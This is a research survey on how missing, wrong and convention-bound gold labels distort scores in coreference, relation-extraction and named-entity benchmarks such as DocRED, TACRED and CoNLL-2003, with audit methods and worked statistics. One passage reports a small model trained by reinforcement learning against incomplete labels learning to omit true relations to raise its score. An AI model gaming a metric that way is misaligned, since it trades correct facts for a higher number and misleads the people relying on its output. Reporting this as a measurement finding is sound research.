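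Tan, Xu and colleagues describe a real error by the best model they tested. A document introduces the journalist Kurt Tucholsky and later says that "he" was co-editor of the magazine Die Weltbühne. The model did not report the magazine as Tucholsky's employer, which they attribute to its failure to work out who "he" was. Changing the rule about singletons or loosening the matching rule would not have made up for the missing relation.

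The 2026 competition also exposed a weakness on long documents. Two fine-tuned language models with similar designs, LatticeNLP and UWB, had almost the same overall score (74.32 and 73.83). As the distance between an entity's first and last mention grew, LatticeNLP's score held steady, while UWB's fell by about 15 points on the documents where that distance was longest. On a set of French novels, LatticeNLP scored 80.2 and UWB 60.5. Both were trained on the same labels and scored against the same gold annotation, so annotation conventions can't easily explain the difference.

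A more direct way to separate the two problems is to give a model the gold mentions and have it only group them. Chen, Fan and colleagues did this with a 2018 system trained on part of PreCo, and its F1 rose from 77.3% to 81.6%. Disagreement over what to mark, including singletons, accounted for only 4.3 of the 22.7 missing points. The other 18.4 came from grouping. A model can still lose points there for breaking a convention, for example by not linking "Lee" to "the chair", or because the annotators missed a link.

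Making small changes to the text tests understanding without relying on a dataset's rules about mentions. In Porada's thesis, language models did well on standard benchmarks but often failed after such changes, which should not trouble a human reader. The models included RoBERTa and Llama 3.1, which are now old, so the failure rates may not hold for current systems.

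## Missing annotations that turn correct answers into errors

If annotators overlook a true relation, a model that finds it gets a false positive. Gaps like this are common in relation datasets, because nobody can check every possible relation in a long text. They can also flatter a model by hiding the facts it missed. Take another invented passage:

> Ana Horvat married Paul Lind in Graz, Austria. Their daughter Eva studied in Vienna.

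Suppose the task covers four relations (spouse, child, country and citizenship). The annotators recorded two facts, and a model returns seven.

| Model output | In the gold annotation | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Horvat, spouse, Lind | Yes | Yes |
| Graz, country, Austria | Yes | Yes |
| Lind, spouse, Horvat | No | Yes |
| Horvat, child, Eva | No | Yes |
| Lind, child, Eva | No | Yes |
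| Vienna, country, Austria | No | No, although it is true |
| Eva, citizenship, Austria | No | No |

The model's precision is 2/7, or 29%, and its F1 is 44%. If the annotators had recorded all five supported facts, only the last two answers would be errors, and precision would be 71% and F1 83%.

### Why annotators cannot check everything

The number of possible relations grows with the square of the number of entities. Ten entities form 90 ordered pairs, 20 form 380, and 40 form 1,560. DocRED texts average 19.5 entities and about 390 pairs, which is slightly more pairs than 19.5 entities would form, because texts with many entities raise the average. With 96 relation types, the average text has more than 37,000 possible facts.

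DocRED's annotators worked mainly from suggested relations, a procedure known as recommend-revise. They received about 28 suggestions per text and rejected nearly half of them, whereas a later revision of the dataset contains about 30 relations per text. Most suggestions came from Wikidata, so the recorded facts are not a random sample of the true ones.

### Re-annotating DocRED

In *Revisiting DocRED*, Tan and colleagues looked for relations missing from the gold annotation of 4,053 documents. They pooled the outputs of three relation-extraction models and had people check the relations that the annotation lacked. They also repaired some coreference chains. The revised dataset, Re-DocRED, has about 35 relations per evaluation document, up from about 12. Models trained and tested on it scored about 13 F1 points higher than models trained and tested on the original dataset.

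The 13-point difference reflects changes to the training labels as well as the effect of missing test labels. A high F1 is also easier to reach when true relations are more common, because an uncertain answer is then more likely to be right.

The missing labels in DocRED imply a very low ceiling on the score of a system that finds every relation. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (Sun, 2026) reports 12,275 relations in DocRED and 34,631 in Re-DocRED for the same 998 documents, or 12.3 and 34.7 per document. A system that returned all 34.7 and was scored against the original 12.3 would have 100% recall but 35% precision (12.3/34.7), giving an F1 of 52%. These scores are calculated from the published counts, not measured in an experiment, and they assume that the revised labels are complete and the original ones correct.

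A fine-tuned model nevertheless scored 64% on the original labels, 12 points above that ceiling, because it had learned which true relations the annotators tended to record. When Tan and colleagues tested a model trained on the original labels against the revised ones, its precision was about 92% and its recall about 32%. Those figures imply that it returned about 12 relations per document, almost exactly as many as the original annotators recorded.

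To isolate the effect of missing labels, Tan and colleagues deleted 30% of the positive labels from Re-TACRED, a corrected version of TACRED. F1 fell from 90.90% to 68.52%. Randomly deleting 30% of the test labels alone would lower a score of 90.90% only to about 75%, so missing test labels cannot explain the whole drop. Each deleted training label also becomes an example that trains the model to answer "no relation" where a relation exists.

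### The same answers scored against both versions

Sun's study keeps the model's answers fixed and changes only the gold annotation. GPT-5.2, prompted with a few examples, extracted relations from the 998 documents. The table shows how its 15,825 answers score against each version of the annotation.

| | DocRED | Re-DocRED |
|---|---|---|
| Gold relations | 12,275 | 34,631 |
| Answers that match | 4,241 | 7,302 |
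| Precision | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| Recall | 34.5% | 21.1% |
| F1 | 30.2% | 28.9% |

About 3,060 more answers count as correct under the revised labels, so at least 26% of the apparent false positives on DocRED were correct. But F1 falls slightly, because GPT-5.2 returned only about 16 relations per document and most of the relations it missed were absent from the original labels. The original labels also overstated its recall, which suggests that the facts annotators recorded were easier for the model to find as well.

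Missing labels therefore do not explain GPT-5.2's low F1 on DocRED. Some of the remaining errors come from formatting. In about 1,300 answers, the model named an entity in a way the scoring program could not match to the document's list. GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and a model that returned more of the true relations would gain more from the revision.

Sun also compared ways for the model to improve its first answers. In Self-Refine and Reflexion, the model criticises its own output and revises it. In constraint feedback, a program uses logical rules, such as "if A is B's spouse, B is A's spouse", to find implied relations that are missing, and gives these to the model.

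| Method | F1 on DocRED | F1 on Re-DocRED |
|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 29.8% | 28.6% |
| Self-Refine | 32.9% | 27.2% |
| Reflexion | 32.7% | 27.7% |
| Constraint feedback | 29.4% | 29.6% |

Self-Refine ranks first of the four methods on the original labels and last on the revised ones. Constraint feedback moves from last to first, but its one-point lead over the first answer alone was not statistically significant by Sun's threshold.

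The definition of F1 explains much of this reversal. Deleting an answer raises F1 if its chance of matching a gold label is less than half the current F1, and adding an answer raises F1 if its chance is above that threshold. With F1 near 30%, the threshold is about 15%. Self-Refine deleted 6,942 answers, of which 14% matched the original labels and 31% matched the revised ones, so the deletions slightly raised F1 on DocRED and lowered it on Re-DocRED. The additions prompted by constraint feedback matched the original labels 13.7% of the time and the revised ones 43.1% of the time, so they slightly lowered F1 on DocRED and raised it on Re-DocRED. Nearly half of Self-Refine's gain on DocRED came instead from the second pass writing more entity names in a form that the program could match.

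Training can also exploit missing annotations to raise scores. Sun fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on DocRED and then used reinforcement learning with a reward based mainly on F1 against DocRED's labels. The reinforcement learning added 2.5 points on DocRED but nothing on Re-DocRED. About 20% of the answers that the model learned to leave out were true relations.

### An unannotated answer can still be wrong

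Han and colleagues doubted the labels because GPT-4 returned so many unannotated spans. But they define these only as answers that annotators did not mark, so the counts don't show how many of the answers are right. The counts can still be used to calculate the most that missing labels could explain. The fifth column of the table is calculated as if every unannotated span were correct and added to the gold annotation.

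| Task and dataset | Apparent errors | Unannotated spans | Reported F1 | F1 if all were correct | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, CoNLL04 | 554 | 188 (33.9%) | 26.5% | 61% | 78.8% |
| Event triggers, ACE 2005 | 460 | 178 (38.7%) | 41.6% | 71% | 77.1% |
| Names, CoNLL-2003 | 1,948 | 227 (11.7%) | 72.3% | 76% | 94.6% |

Missing labels could in principle account for much of the gap on relations and event triggers, but for only about 4 of the 22 points on names. Even on this generous assumption, GPT-4 still scores below the trained systems, although nobody knows how those systems would score against the enlarged gold annotation.

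The real effect is certainly smaller, because some unannotated answers are wrong. In Universal NER v2, for example, GPT-5 Mini marked nearly twice as many entities as human annotators did in one set of English sentences, and many of the extras were probably not names.

In *Kastor*, Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues (2025) measured the share of apparent false positives that were correct answers missing from the annotations. They trained small models to extract names, birth dates and death dates from the openings of Wikipedia articles about people. An expert then checked each apparent false positive against the text.

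| What the model learned from | Apparent false positives that were correct |
|---|---|
| Only people with all the required details on record | 32% |
| People with any combination of details | 52% |
| The same kind of data, after the expert had corrected the labels | 68% |

All three models were scored against the same test labels, so the large differences come from the models. The first model had seen only complete records, and it often filled in details that an article did not contain. A common error of the other two was turning a year in the text into a full date. A reader therefore cannot discount every model's false positives by the same percentage, even on a single benchmark.

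Language models that propose missing relations also produce many wrong ones. *Re2-DocRED* (Heng, Tong and Wong, 2026) used two Llama models to look for relations that earlier annotators had missed. Only 32.6% of the proposals were already in the dataset or were approved by all five human checkers. Accepting every proposal that at least one checker approved would raise the figure to at most about 41%.

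### Adding the missing labels

The most thorough remedy is to have people read each text and consider every pair of entities. With 390 pairs per document, this is realistic only for a small sample. Larger projects have people check the pooled outputs of several systems, as Tan and colleagues did. Pooling finds many omissions with a reasonable amount of work, but it misses any relation that no system outputs.

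Re-DocRED is still missing some annotations. DocGNRE, a later dataset, added relations that GPT-3.5 suggested and people checked. Heng and colleagues then added more relations, using logical rules and the proposals that all five checkers accepted. The table shows how AutoRE, a language model fine-tuned on Re-DocRED, scored as the gold annotation of the same documents grew.

| Test labels | Gold relations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
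|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-DocRED | 17,448 | 65.6% | 48.3% | 55.6% |
| DocGNRE | 19,526 | 66.3% | 43.5% | 52.5% |
| Re2-DocRED | 29,268 | 68.6% | 29.8% | 41.6% |

Precision hardly changed, which means few of AutoRE's apparent false positives were among the new labels. AutoRE had not returned most of the added relations, so the new labels lowered its F1 by 14 points.

Part of this growth reflects a choice of convention. Rules alone added 5,407 relations to DocGNRE, many of them reversed versions of existing relations, such as "participant" and "participant of". A dataset's creators may reasonably record only one direction. REDFM, a multilingual relation dataset, includes only one by design, so Heng and colleagues did not apply their rules to its Mandarin test set. Their models and checkers still raised the number of relations there from 663 to 1,391.

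The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how many relations both missed. In the Mandarin test set, the original annotation had 663 relations. The new search found 1,076, including 348 of those. So the original annotators had found 32% (348/1,076) of the relations in the new search. If they had found the same share of all true relations, the total would be 663/0.32, or about 2,050. The combined set of 1,391 would still be missing about 660.

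This calculation, known as capture-recapture, assumes that the two searches are independent and that every accepted relation is correct. Both searches probably find the obvious facts and miss the obscure ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

Ringwald and colleagues saw the same limit of pooling on a smaller scale. Their expert had already corrected the test labels using an earlier model's answers, but a later model still returned, on average, 70 correct facts missing from those labels.

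Checking annotations against logical rules takes less work, because a program can apply the rules to the gold annotation before anyone runs a model. Sun applied ten rules to both versions of DocRED. In the original, 18% of the relations implied by the rules were missing, compared with 3% in the revision. For instance, one rule is that if a region contains a town, the town is located in the region. Annotators had left out the second relation in 114 of 618 cases.

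A high rate of broken rules is a good warning sign, but a low rate does not show that a dataset is complete. The ten rules could derive only 6.8% of the relations that the revision added. For every 100 facts in the original dataset, the rules identified fewer than 2 missing facts, while the revision added more than 180.

### Leaving unlabelled fields out of the score

Some benchmarks avoid the problem by scoring only the fields that annotators labelled. In *From Pixels to Pairs*, Anvari (2026) tested small language models on forms and receipts. One of the datasets, SROIE, labels only the company, address, date and total on each receipt. A model may also extract other information, such as a tax number or the time of sale. Counting these extractions as false positives would penalise the model for reading the receipt correctly, so Anvari's measures ignore any field without a gold label.

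As a result, invented fields do not affect the scores. A model that returns the four correct values and 20 made-up ones scores the same as a model that returns only the four. An invented value in a labelled field does lower the score. When scanning software had garbled a date, one model turned it into a plausible but wrong date and lost credit. The same error in the time of sale, which is not labelled, would not have changed the score.

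This approach works well for SROIE because the four labelled fields are fixed in advance, so a scoring program can ignore all others. DocRED's gaps are spread across all its relation types, and a missing label can mean that an annotator rejected the relation or that nobody considered it. A project that keeps its rejected suggestions could score models only on relations that a person has judged, though the score wouldn't measure performance on the rest.

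Ignoring extra answers is risky for someone choosing a system to fill a database, because any facts the system invents would go into the records. Pooling is safer if the pool includes the outputs of every system being compared. Otherwise, a new model that finds facts the older ones missed will still lose points for them.

If only the original, incomplete labels are available, separate precision and recall scores are more informative than F1, because missing labels lower measured precision but can raise measured recall.

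## Auditing a sample of apparent errors

Hidden conventions, unclear boundaries and missing labels can make a correct answer look like an error. To learn how often that happens for a particular model and benchmark, someone has to read a sample of the disagreements between the model's answers and the labels and decide which is right. A hundred cases give a rough estimate if the sample is random and the judges don't know which answer came from the model.

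### How to run an audit

1. Fix the matching rule and list every disagreement between the model and the gold annotation. Treat a false positive and a false negative about the same item as one case, so that "Keller" for "Marta Keller" appears once.
2. Draw cases from the list at random.
3. Show each case to two trained people, with the text, the annotation guidelines and the two answers in random order. One of the answers may be "no label".
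4. Have each person decide independently whether only the first answer is right, only the second is, both are defensible, or neither is. A program then translates these choices into "model wrong", "gold wrong", "both defensible" and "neither".
5. Have a third person settle the differences, and publish how often the first two agreed.
6. Report the share of cases in each category, with an interval.

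In the Leeds passage, the judges would mark "Danubia Vienna" as "gold wrong", "Keller" as "model wrong" and the second "Leeds" as "both defensible". "Austrian" is a model error because the CoNLL-2003 rules settle the case, but the judges can note separately that nobody gave the model that rule.

The "neither" option matters because the model and the annotators can make different mistakes about the same item. In *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention*, an expert reviewed cases where the model and the human label disagreed about the purpose of a text message. In the test set, the human label was wrong in 39% of these cases, the model in 55%, and both in 6%.

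Judges also need to agree on what the guidelines mean. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, reviewers audited labels for whether an article shares its data and corrected about a third of them. Most corrections were needed because the original readers had used different definitions, not because they had overlooked something.

The usual 95% interval for a share *p* found in a sample of *n* cases is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the gold annotation is wrong in 47 of 100 cases, the margin is about 10 points either way, so the share among all the model's errors could be from 37% to 57%. A sample of 400 cases would halve the margin. The formula works badly for shares near zero, where the Wilson interval is more suitable. For 6 cases in 100, the Wilson interval is 2.8% to 12.5%.

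Both intervals assume the cases are independent. One ruling on "ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO" decides all 41 such listings in CoNLL-2003, so a sample with many of them contains less information than the same number of independent cases.

### One hundred errors on each version of CoNLL-2003

Rücker and Akbik trained the same kind of model on four versions of CoNLL-2003 and sampled 100 of its errors on each. Two judges independently decided whether the model was wrong, the annotation was wrong, or both answers were defensible. The table covers three of the versions. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures, assuming that every error lowers the score by the same amount.

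| Version of the data | F1 | Errors where the gold label was wrong | Points lost to wrong labels | Points lost for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CoNLL-2003 | 93.9% | 47% | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Earlier revision that CleanCoNLL started from | 94.3% | 31% | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| CleanCoNLL | 97.0% | 6% | 0.2 | 2.8 |

The fourth version was CleanCoNLL before its creators restored the "miscellaneous" label for nationality adjectives, and it gave almost the same result, 7%.

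Relabelling removed nearly all the loss caused by wrong labels. The loss from other causes stayed at about 3 points, within a sampling error of around half a point. So even on the original data, about half of the model's apparent errors were not caused by wrong labels.

The judges were the same people who had corrected the labels. People who have already rejected an original label will probably reject it again, and they tend to accept labels they chose themselves. Both tendencies would widen the gap between 47% and 6%. Rücker and Akbik acknowledge that using the same people was not ideal and cite a lack of time.

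The judges' choice of rules could also matter, because CleanCoNLL treats national teams differently from the original. A judge who applied CleanCoNLL's rules to the original data would count "Japan, organisation" as correct, but one who used the original rules would count it as a model error.

### Hard cases and control cases in TACRED

Random sampling spends much of the judges' time on ordinary cases. Someone who wants to find as many wrong labels as possible will look where models fail, as did Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *TACRED Revisited*. They ran 49 relation-extraction models on TACRED's test set and selected two groups:

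- 1,923 hard examples, in which at least half of the models disagreed with the gold label
- 427 control examples, in which at least 39 models agreed with it, with no more than 20 for each relation type

Two trained linguists relabelled both groups. For each example, they saw a list of the original label, the models' answers and other relations that fitted the entity types. The list was in alphabetical order, with "no relation" last, so the linguists could not tell where a label came from. A third linguist settled disagreements and could consider the original label.

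The linguists changed 49.9% of the labels on the hard examples and 8.9% of those on the control examples. On the hard examples, they agreed with each other (kappa 0.85) far more than their revised labels agreed with the crowd workers' original ones (kappa 0.44). The crowd workers had recorded Havana as a city where Alan Gross lived, based on a sentence in which he "was arrested at the Havana airport". In another sentence, they had missed that two men were cousins.

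With the revised labels, the average F1 of the 49 models rose from 62.1% to 70.1%.

The 49.9% covers only the hard examples, which make up 12% of the 15,509 examples in the test set. They were selected because models disagreed with their labels, so the rate does not apply to TACRED as a whole. All the revised labels together amount to 6.4% of the test set.

The linguists changed 8.9% of the control labels, but that rate can't be applied to the remaining examples either, because the controls have a different mix of labels. Nearly four fifths of the test set is labeled "no relation", but only 20 of the 427 controls are. The linguists changed none of those 20 labels and 38 of the other 407.

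The published counts allow a rough estimate for the whole test set:

| Part of the test set | Examples | Share of labels wrong | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard examples | 1,923 | 49.9% | 960 |
| Other examples labelled with a relation | about 1,990 | 9.3% (38 of 407 controls) | about 190 |
| Other examples labelled "no relation" | about 11,590 | 0% to 14% (0 of 20 controls) | 0 to about 1,600 |

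The total is between about 7% and 18% of the test set, and most of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 controls with no relation. TACRED's creators had earlier checked 300 random examples and found 6.7% of the labels wrong, which fits the lower end. The estimate assumes that examples of medium difficulty, which belonged to neither group, are mislabeled as often as the controls, but they are probably mislabeled somewhat more often.

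The 8-point rise in F1 is probably too large. Nearly all the corrected labels were ones that most models had disagreed with, so the corrections mostly raised the models' scores. The control group suggests that about 150 wrong labels remain that most models agree with, and correcting those would lower the average F1.

### People judging language models' answers

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023), in *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, did an early audit of this kind for language models. They tested GPT-3, with 12 examples in its prompt, on datasets of drug side effects (ADE) and news (CoNLL04). They tested Flan-T5, a smaller model fine-tuned on the task, on a set of New York Times sentences (NYT).

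Three Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each apparent error. For a false positive, they decided whether the text reasonably supported the relation. For a false negative, they decided whether the gold relation followed from the model's other answers. The researchers overturned an error only if all three workers agreed that it was not one.

| Dataset and model | False positives overturned | False negatives overturned |
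|---|---|---|
| ADE, GPT-3 | 108 of 209 (52%) | 136 of 417 (33%) |
| CoNLL04, GPT-3 | 92 of 183 (50%) | 56 of 152 (37%) |
| NYT, Flan-T5 | 37% | 23% |

In one overturned case, the gold annotation labeled the American ambassador Vernon Walters as living in the United States, while GPT-3 labeled him as working for it. Other cases did not involve wrong labels. For example, exact matching rejected GPT-3's answer "methotrexate" because the gold annotation used the abbreviation "hdmtx".

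These percentages therefore don't measure the rate of label error. The workers judged whether an answer was reasonable, not whether the annotation guidelines called for it, and this favours the model. Requiring all three workers to agree works against the model, but it did not prevent mistakes. For example, they accepted an answer that named Europe as the country Turkey belongs to, based on a sentence about Turks losing hope of joining Europe.

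Wadhwa and colleagues also trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, on the workers' verdicts to predict which apparent errors people would overturn. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen overturned error above a randomly chosen upheld one, so guessing gives 0.5. On CoNLL04, the AUC was 0.88 for false positives but only 0.73 for false negatives. The classifier could therefore help choose which cases people should read first, but not replace their judgement. Researchers now often use large language models as judges instead.

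A comparable audit of a newer model gave a similar share. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026), GPT-5.2 classified 100 doctors' notes by which of 17 kinds of symptom each one recorded. It produced 83 apparent false positives and 22 apparent false negatives.

The researchers judged 45 of the 83 false positives (54%) to be probably correct. In one example, "spastic paraparesis" supported both weakness and spasticity. Sixteen of the other 38 came from misreading a negation, such as marking ataxia as present when the note said "No ataxia". The rest relied on a past problem, a prescribed drug or other weak evidence.

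If all 45 count as correct, GPT-5.2's precision over all its answers rises from about 76% to 89%, and its F1 from 83% to 91%. Hier and colleagues did not recalculate the scores and describe the review as exploratory. The reviewers knew which answers were the model's and read the evidence it quoted, which may have made them more willing to agree. They did not review the false negatives, because the model gave no evidence for symptoms it left out.

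*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports a lower share on a related task, in which a model takes values from a patient's notes and uses them in a medical formula. GPT-5.2 tried 198 problems that another model had got wrong, and failed on 58. Auditors checked these failures by hand and attributed 19 to the gold answers or the scoring and 29 to the model, leaving 10 undecided. They used GPT-5.2's assessment of its own answers as a guide, so they were not blind either.

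Ten of the 19 came from a single fault in how the benchmark handled one formula for illness severity. Without those ten, the share would be 9 of 48, or 19%, instead of 33%.

### A study in which most errors were the model's

In *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) labelled relations between methods, tasks, datasets and similar items in research articles. To find their labelling mistakes, they split the data into ten parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the other nine. A master's student then checked every prediction that disagreed with the original label.

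| Text | Wrong predictions | Annotation at fault | Model at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 796 | 114 (14.3%) | 682 (85.7%) |
| Full articles | 2,162 | 395 (18.3%) | 1,767 (81.7%) |

The student checked every case, so these shares have no sampling error. However, the student had only two options and had to choose one even when both answers were defensible or both were wrong. The wrong predictions also appear to come from small fine-tuned models, not large language models.

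These shares are much lower than CleanCoNLL's 47%, but the labels were not necessarily better, because the share also depends on how many mistakes the model makes. Suppose a test set has 30 wrong labels, and two models both answer those items correctly. A strong model with 30 real errors has 60 apparent errors, half of them due to the labels. A weak model with 300 real errors has 330 apparent errors, only 9% of them due to the labels.

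As models improve, they make fewer real errors but the wrong labels remain, so the share of apparent errors caused by labels tends to rise. That probably accounts for much of the difference here. The best small model that Zhang and Zhang tested averaged an F1 of only about 64% across the relation types in abstracts, compared with 94% for the CoNLL-2003 model. The share found in an audit of an old model therefore can't be applied to a new one.

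### Why agreements need checking too

All these audits except *TACRED Revisited* covered only disagreements between the model and the annotators. Such an audit can never lower a model's score, because when the model and the annotators make the same mistake, the scoring program counts it as a correct answer and nobody reviews it.

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 items and agrees with the gold label on 900, for a score of 90%. Judges read all 100 disagreements and find that the model was right in 40 of them, which raises the score to 94%. But if the model and the gold label are both wrong in 5% of the 900 agreements, 45 of the answers counted as correct are wrong. The model's true accuracy is then (900 − 45 + 40)/1,000, or 89.5%, which is closer to the original score than to the corrected one.

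In general, if *A* is the share of items on which the model and gold agree, *s* the share of those agreements that are wrong, and *g* the share of disagreements in which the model is right:

true accuracy = *A*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *A*)*g*

A model is most likely to share annotators' mistakes when it has learned from their labels. The study of stop-smoking messages is an extreme case. On the test set, the model disagreed with 15% of the human labels, and the expert found that 45% of those labels were wrong, or about 7% of all test labels. On the training set, the model disagreed with only 0.7% of the labels, and the expert found mistakes in about 0.5% of all training labels. If the annotators were equally careful with both sets, the model had reproduced more than nine tenths of their mistakes in the training data, and the review of disagreements missed them all.

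The same thing happens on test data that a model has not seen. The disagreements in the audit of the original CoNLL-2003 cover only about a third of the test labels that Rücker and Akbik changed. Using that audit alone would add 2.8 points to the model's 93.9%, for an estimated true score of nearly 97%. The model had reproduced most of the other changed labels, about 6.5% of the test labels, and counting those as errors lowers the estimate to about 90%. Some of the changed labels reflect new rules about teams, so not all of the 6.5% are mistakes under the original guidelines.

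A zero-shot model should share fewer of the annotators' habits, but it can still misread the same difficult sentence.

Shared mistakes are rare, so finding them takes a larger sample. In the example with 1,000 items, judging 100 disagreements would leave an uncertainty of about 1 point in the final score, while judging 200 agreements would leave nearly 3 points, because any error in the estimate from agreements applies to nine tenths of the data. The most efficient split is about four agreements for every disagreement in this example.

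In extraction, the model and the annotators can also overlook the same name or relation. To find such omissions, someone has to label a few randomly chosen texts without seeing the model's or the annotators' answers.

Auditing disagreements is still a good way to find labels that need correcting. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, Zhang (2026) checked mainly the questions on which one system had scored zero, and corrected 106 of the 1,082 questions in a benchmark about long documents. Zhang points out that the benchmark's overall error rate remains unknown, and that measuring it would take a random sample of all the questions.

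## Correcting the test set

When an audit finds that many gold labels are wrong, most projects use a program to pick out suspect labels and have people check only those, because rereading every label is slow. These reviewers must then decide whether to enforce the benchmark's old rules or write better ones. Teams have chosen differently, and CoNLL-2003 now has at least five corrected versions, whose labels differ on hundreds of words.

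### Finding suspect labels

One method is to train a model on part of the data and see where it disagrees with the labels on the rest. In *CrossWeigh*, Wang, Shang and colleagues split the data into ten parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other nine, after removing every sentence that contained a name from the held-out part. Otherwise, a model that had seen "Chicago" wrongly labelled as a location could repeat the label, and the mistake would go unnoticed. They did this with three random splits. All three runs flagged the football result "Hapoel Haifa 3 Maccabi Tel Aviv 1", in which an annotator had marked only "Tel Aviv" as the second team.

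The same researchers produced a corrected test set, CoNLL++, by hand rather than with this method. Five trained annotators read the whole test set, with two annotators per sentence, and the team corrected 186 of its 3,453 sentences. Wang and colleagues could therefore compare the method with a full human check. The method found more than 75% of the mistakes, and about 25% of its flags were correct. At those rates, a reviewer who read only the flagged sentences would read about 560 instead of 3,453 and find about 140 of the 186 faulty ones.

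Another method is to take votes from many models. Reiss, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus*, used the 16 systems from the original 2003 competition and two groups of 17 small models that they trained themselves. They treated a label as suspect if fewer than seven models in a group agreed with it. They chose mediocre models because a very accurate one tends to reproduce the corpus's mistakes. Using different kinds of models also helped, since the 2003 systems and the newer models had in common only about a quarter of the confirmed label errors they found.

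People checked 3,182 suspect labels and found that 850 (27%) were wrong. While reading, they noticed another 470 wrong labels nearby, so the votes had missed at least a third of the errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* reports a higher rate for automatic flagging. Its crowd workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, averaged over several datasets. These rates are hard to compare because a stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more errors.

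### Language models as error detectors

A language model can judge a label without training on the dataset. Plum, Bernardy and Ranasinghe (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?*, using Luxembourgish sentences that programs had labelled, mainly from Wikipedia links. Two native speakers decided whether all the labels in each of 500 sentences were correct and resolved their disagreements. Seven models then judged the same sentences.

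GPT-5 matched the final human verdict on 405 sentences (kappa 0.62), while the two speakers had agreed with each other on 414 (kappa 0.66). GPT-5-mini gave the same answers as GPT-5 at about a seventh of the cost. The open model GPT-OSS-120B reached a kappa of only 0.47, and Gemma 3 27B did worse than chance, partly because it rejected every sentence that rightly had no names in it.

Among the sentences the speakers had approved, GPT-5 rejected every one that contained a name of the miscellaneous type. CoNLL-2003's rules for that type are hard to guess, so a model without the guidelines might well flag correct labels there, such as the one on "Italian".

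These results also come from much noisier data than a typical benchmark. The speakers approved only 182 of the 500 sentences. If a model caught 90% of faulty sentences and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones, 94% of its flags would be correct on the Luxembourgish sample, but only 34% would be correct on the CoNLL-2003 test set, where 186 of 3,453 sentences are faulty.

A language model can also label the text, and every difference from the gold annotation then becomes a flag. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* reports that GPT-OSS-120B reached at best 85% F1 against corrected labels on part of CoNLL-2003. That means roughly 1,450 wrong or missing labels among 9,685 names, while the original annotators mislabeled or missed only 556. Even if the model were right about all 556, fewer than 30% of its flags would point to a gold error.

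The prompt also affected the kinds of errors the model made. With one prompt, half of its errors were wrong types, while with another, 43% were names that did not exist. The same model would therefore flag different labels depending on the prompt. Both studies used models from 2025, and stronger models should raise fewer false alarms.

### The three phases of CleanCoNLL

Rücker and Akbik started from the version of the dataset that Reiss and colleagues had corrected. To find remaining label errors, they used both an outside source of facts and cases where models disagreed with the labels.

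In phase 1, Rücker and Akbik used AIDA, a dataset in which another group of experts had linked names in the same news stories to Wikipedia pages. AIDA had links for 78.9% of the 34,941 names. A link shows what a name refers to, so "CHINA" in a football report leads to the page for the national team. Wikidata classes that page as a sports team, and Rücker and Akbik had decided that sports teams are organisations. Rules like this determined the type of 4,163 of the 5,595 linked pages. Two people labelled the other 1,432 by hand and agreed on 94.9% of them.

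Some links were missing or wrong. For example, AIDA linked "England" in "England manager Glenn Hoddle" to the country instead of the team. Phase 2 therefore added three rounds of checking with the *CrossWeigh* method. Each round used models trained on the labels as corrected so far.

| Round | What the models predicted | Flagged | Changed after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boundaries and types | 1,020 annotations | 521 (51%) |
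| 2 | Types only | 709 annotations | 98 (14%) |
| 3 | Boundaries only | 726 sentences | 450 (62%) |

The links had changed the label of "Italian" to organisation wherever the word referred to Italy's football team. In Phase 3, Rücker and Akbik restored the old convention for such adjectives by changing their labels back to miscellaneous, partly by program and partly by hand.

Phase 3 reduced the share of labels that differed from the original corpus from 14.9% to 7.0%, so this one convention had accounted for more than half of the difference. The 7.0% consists of 1,832 names with a new type and 625 that were new or had new boundaries. In the test set, the share was 9.4%.

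Those figures still include deliberate changes to the annotation rules. CleanCoNLL has 1,246 fewer locations and 1,169 more organisations than the original corpus, partly because it relabels national teams from locations to organisations.

### Why the corrected versions disagree

Rueda and colleagues compared three earlier corrections of the test set before making their own, CoNLL#. The three were CoNLL++, CoNLL-CODAIT by Reiss and colleagues, and ReCoNLL, which was made by looking for names with different labels in the training and test data. The table shows how many tokens (words and punctuation marks) have different labels in each pair of versions.

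| | CoNLL++ | ReCoNLL | CoNLL-CODAIT | CoNLL# |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 309 | 105 | 565 | 457 |
| CoNLL++ | | 276 | 544 | 261 |
| ReCoNLL | | | 599 | 360 |
| CoNLL-CODAIT | | | | 494 |

The corrections in CoNLL++ and ReCoNLL overlap surprisingly little. CoNLL++ changed 309 tokens and ReCoNLL changed 105, for a total of 414. Each identical change lowers the number of differences between the two versions from that total by two. The versions have 276 differences, so they share at most 69 changes.

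Many of the differences between CoNLL++ and ReCoNLL were oversights. When Rueda and colleagues reviewed them, they preferred CoNLL++ in 69% of cases and ReCoNLL in 27%, and rejected both in the rest. For instance, the CoNLL++ annotators had noticed that "ARAB CONTRACTORS" is an Egyptian football club.

The differences from CoNLL-CODAIT arose mainly from changes to the annotation rules. Most visibly, CoNLL-CODAIT relabelled national teams as organisations, while CoNLL++ and CoNLL# kept the original rule. Rueda and colleagues accepted CoNLL-CODAIT's label in only 4.9% of the disagreements at this stage, but many of the labels they rejected follow a different rule and are not careless mistakes.

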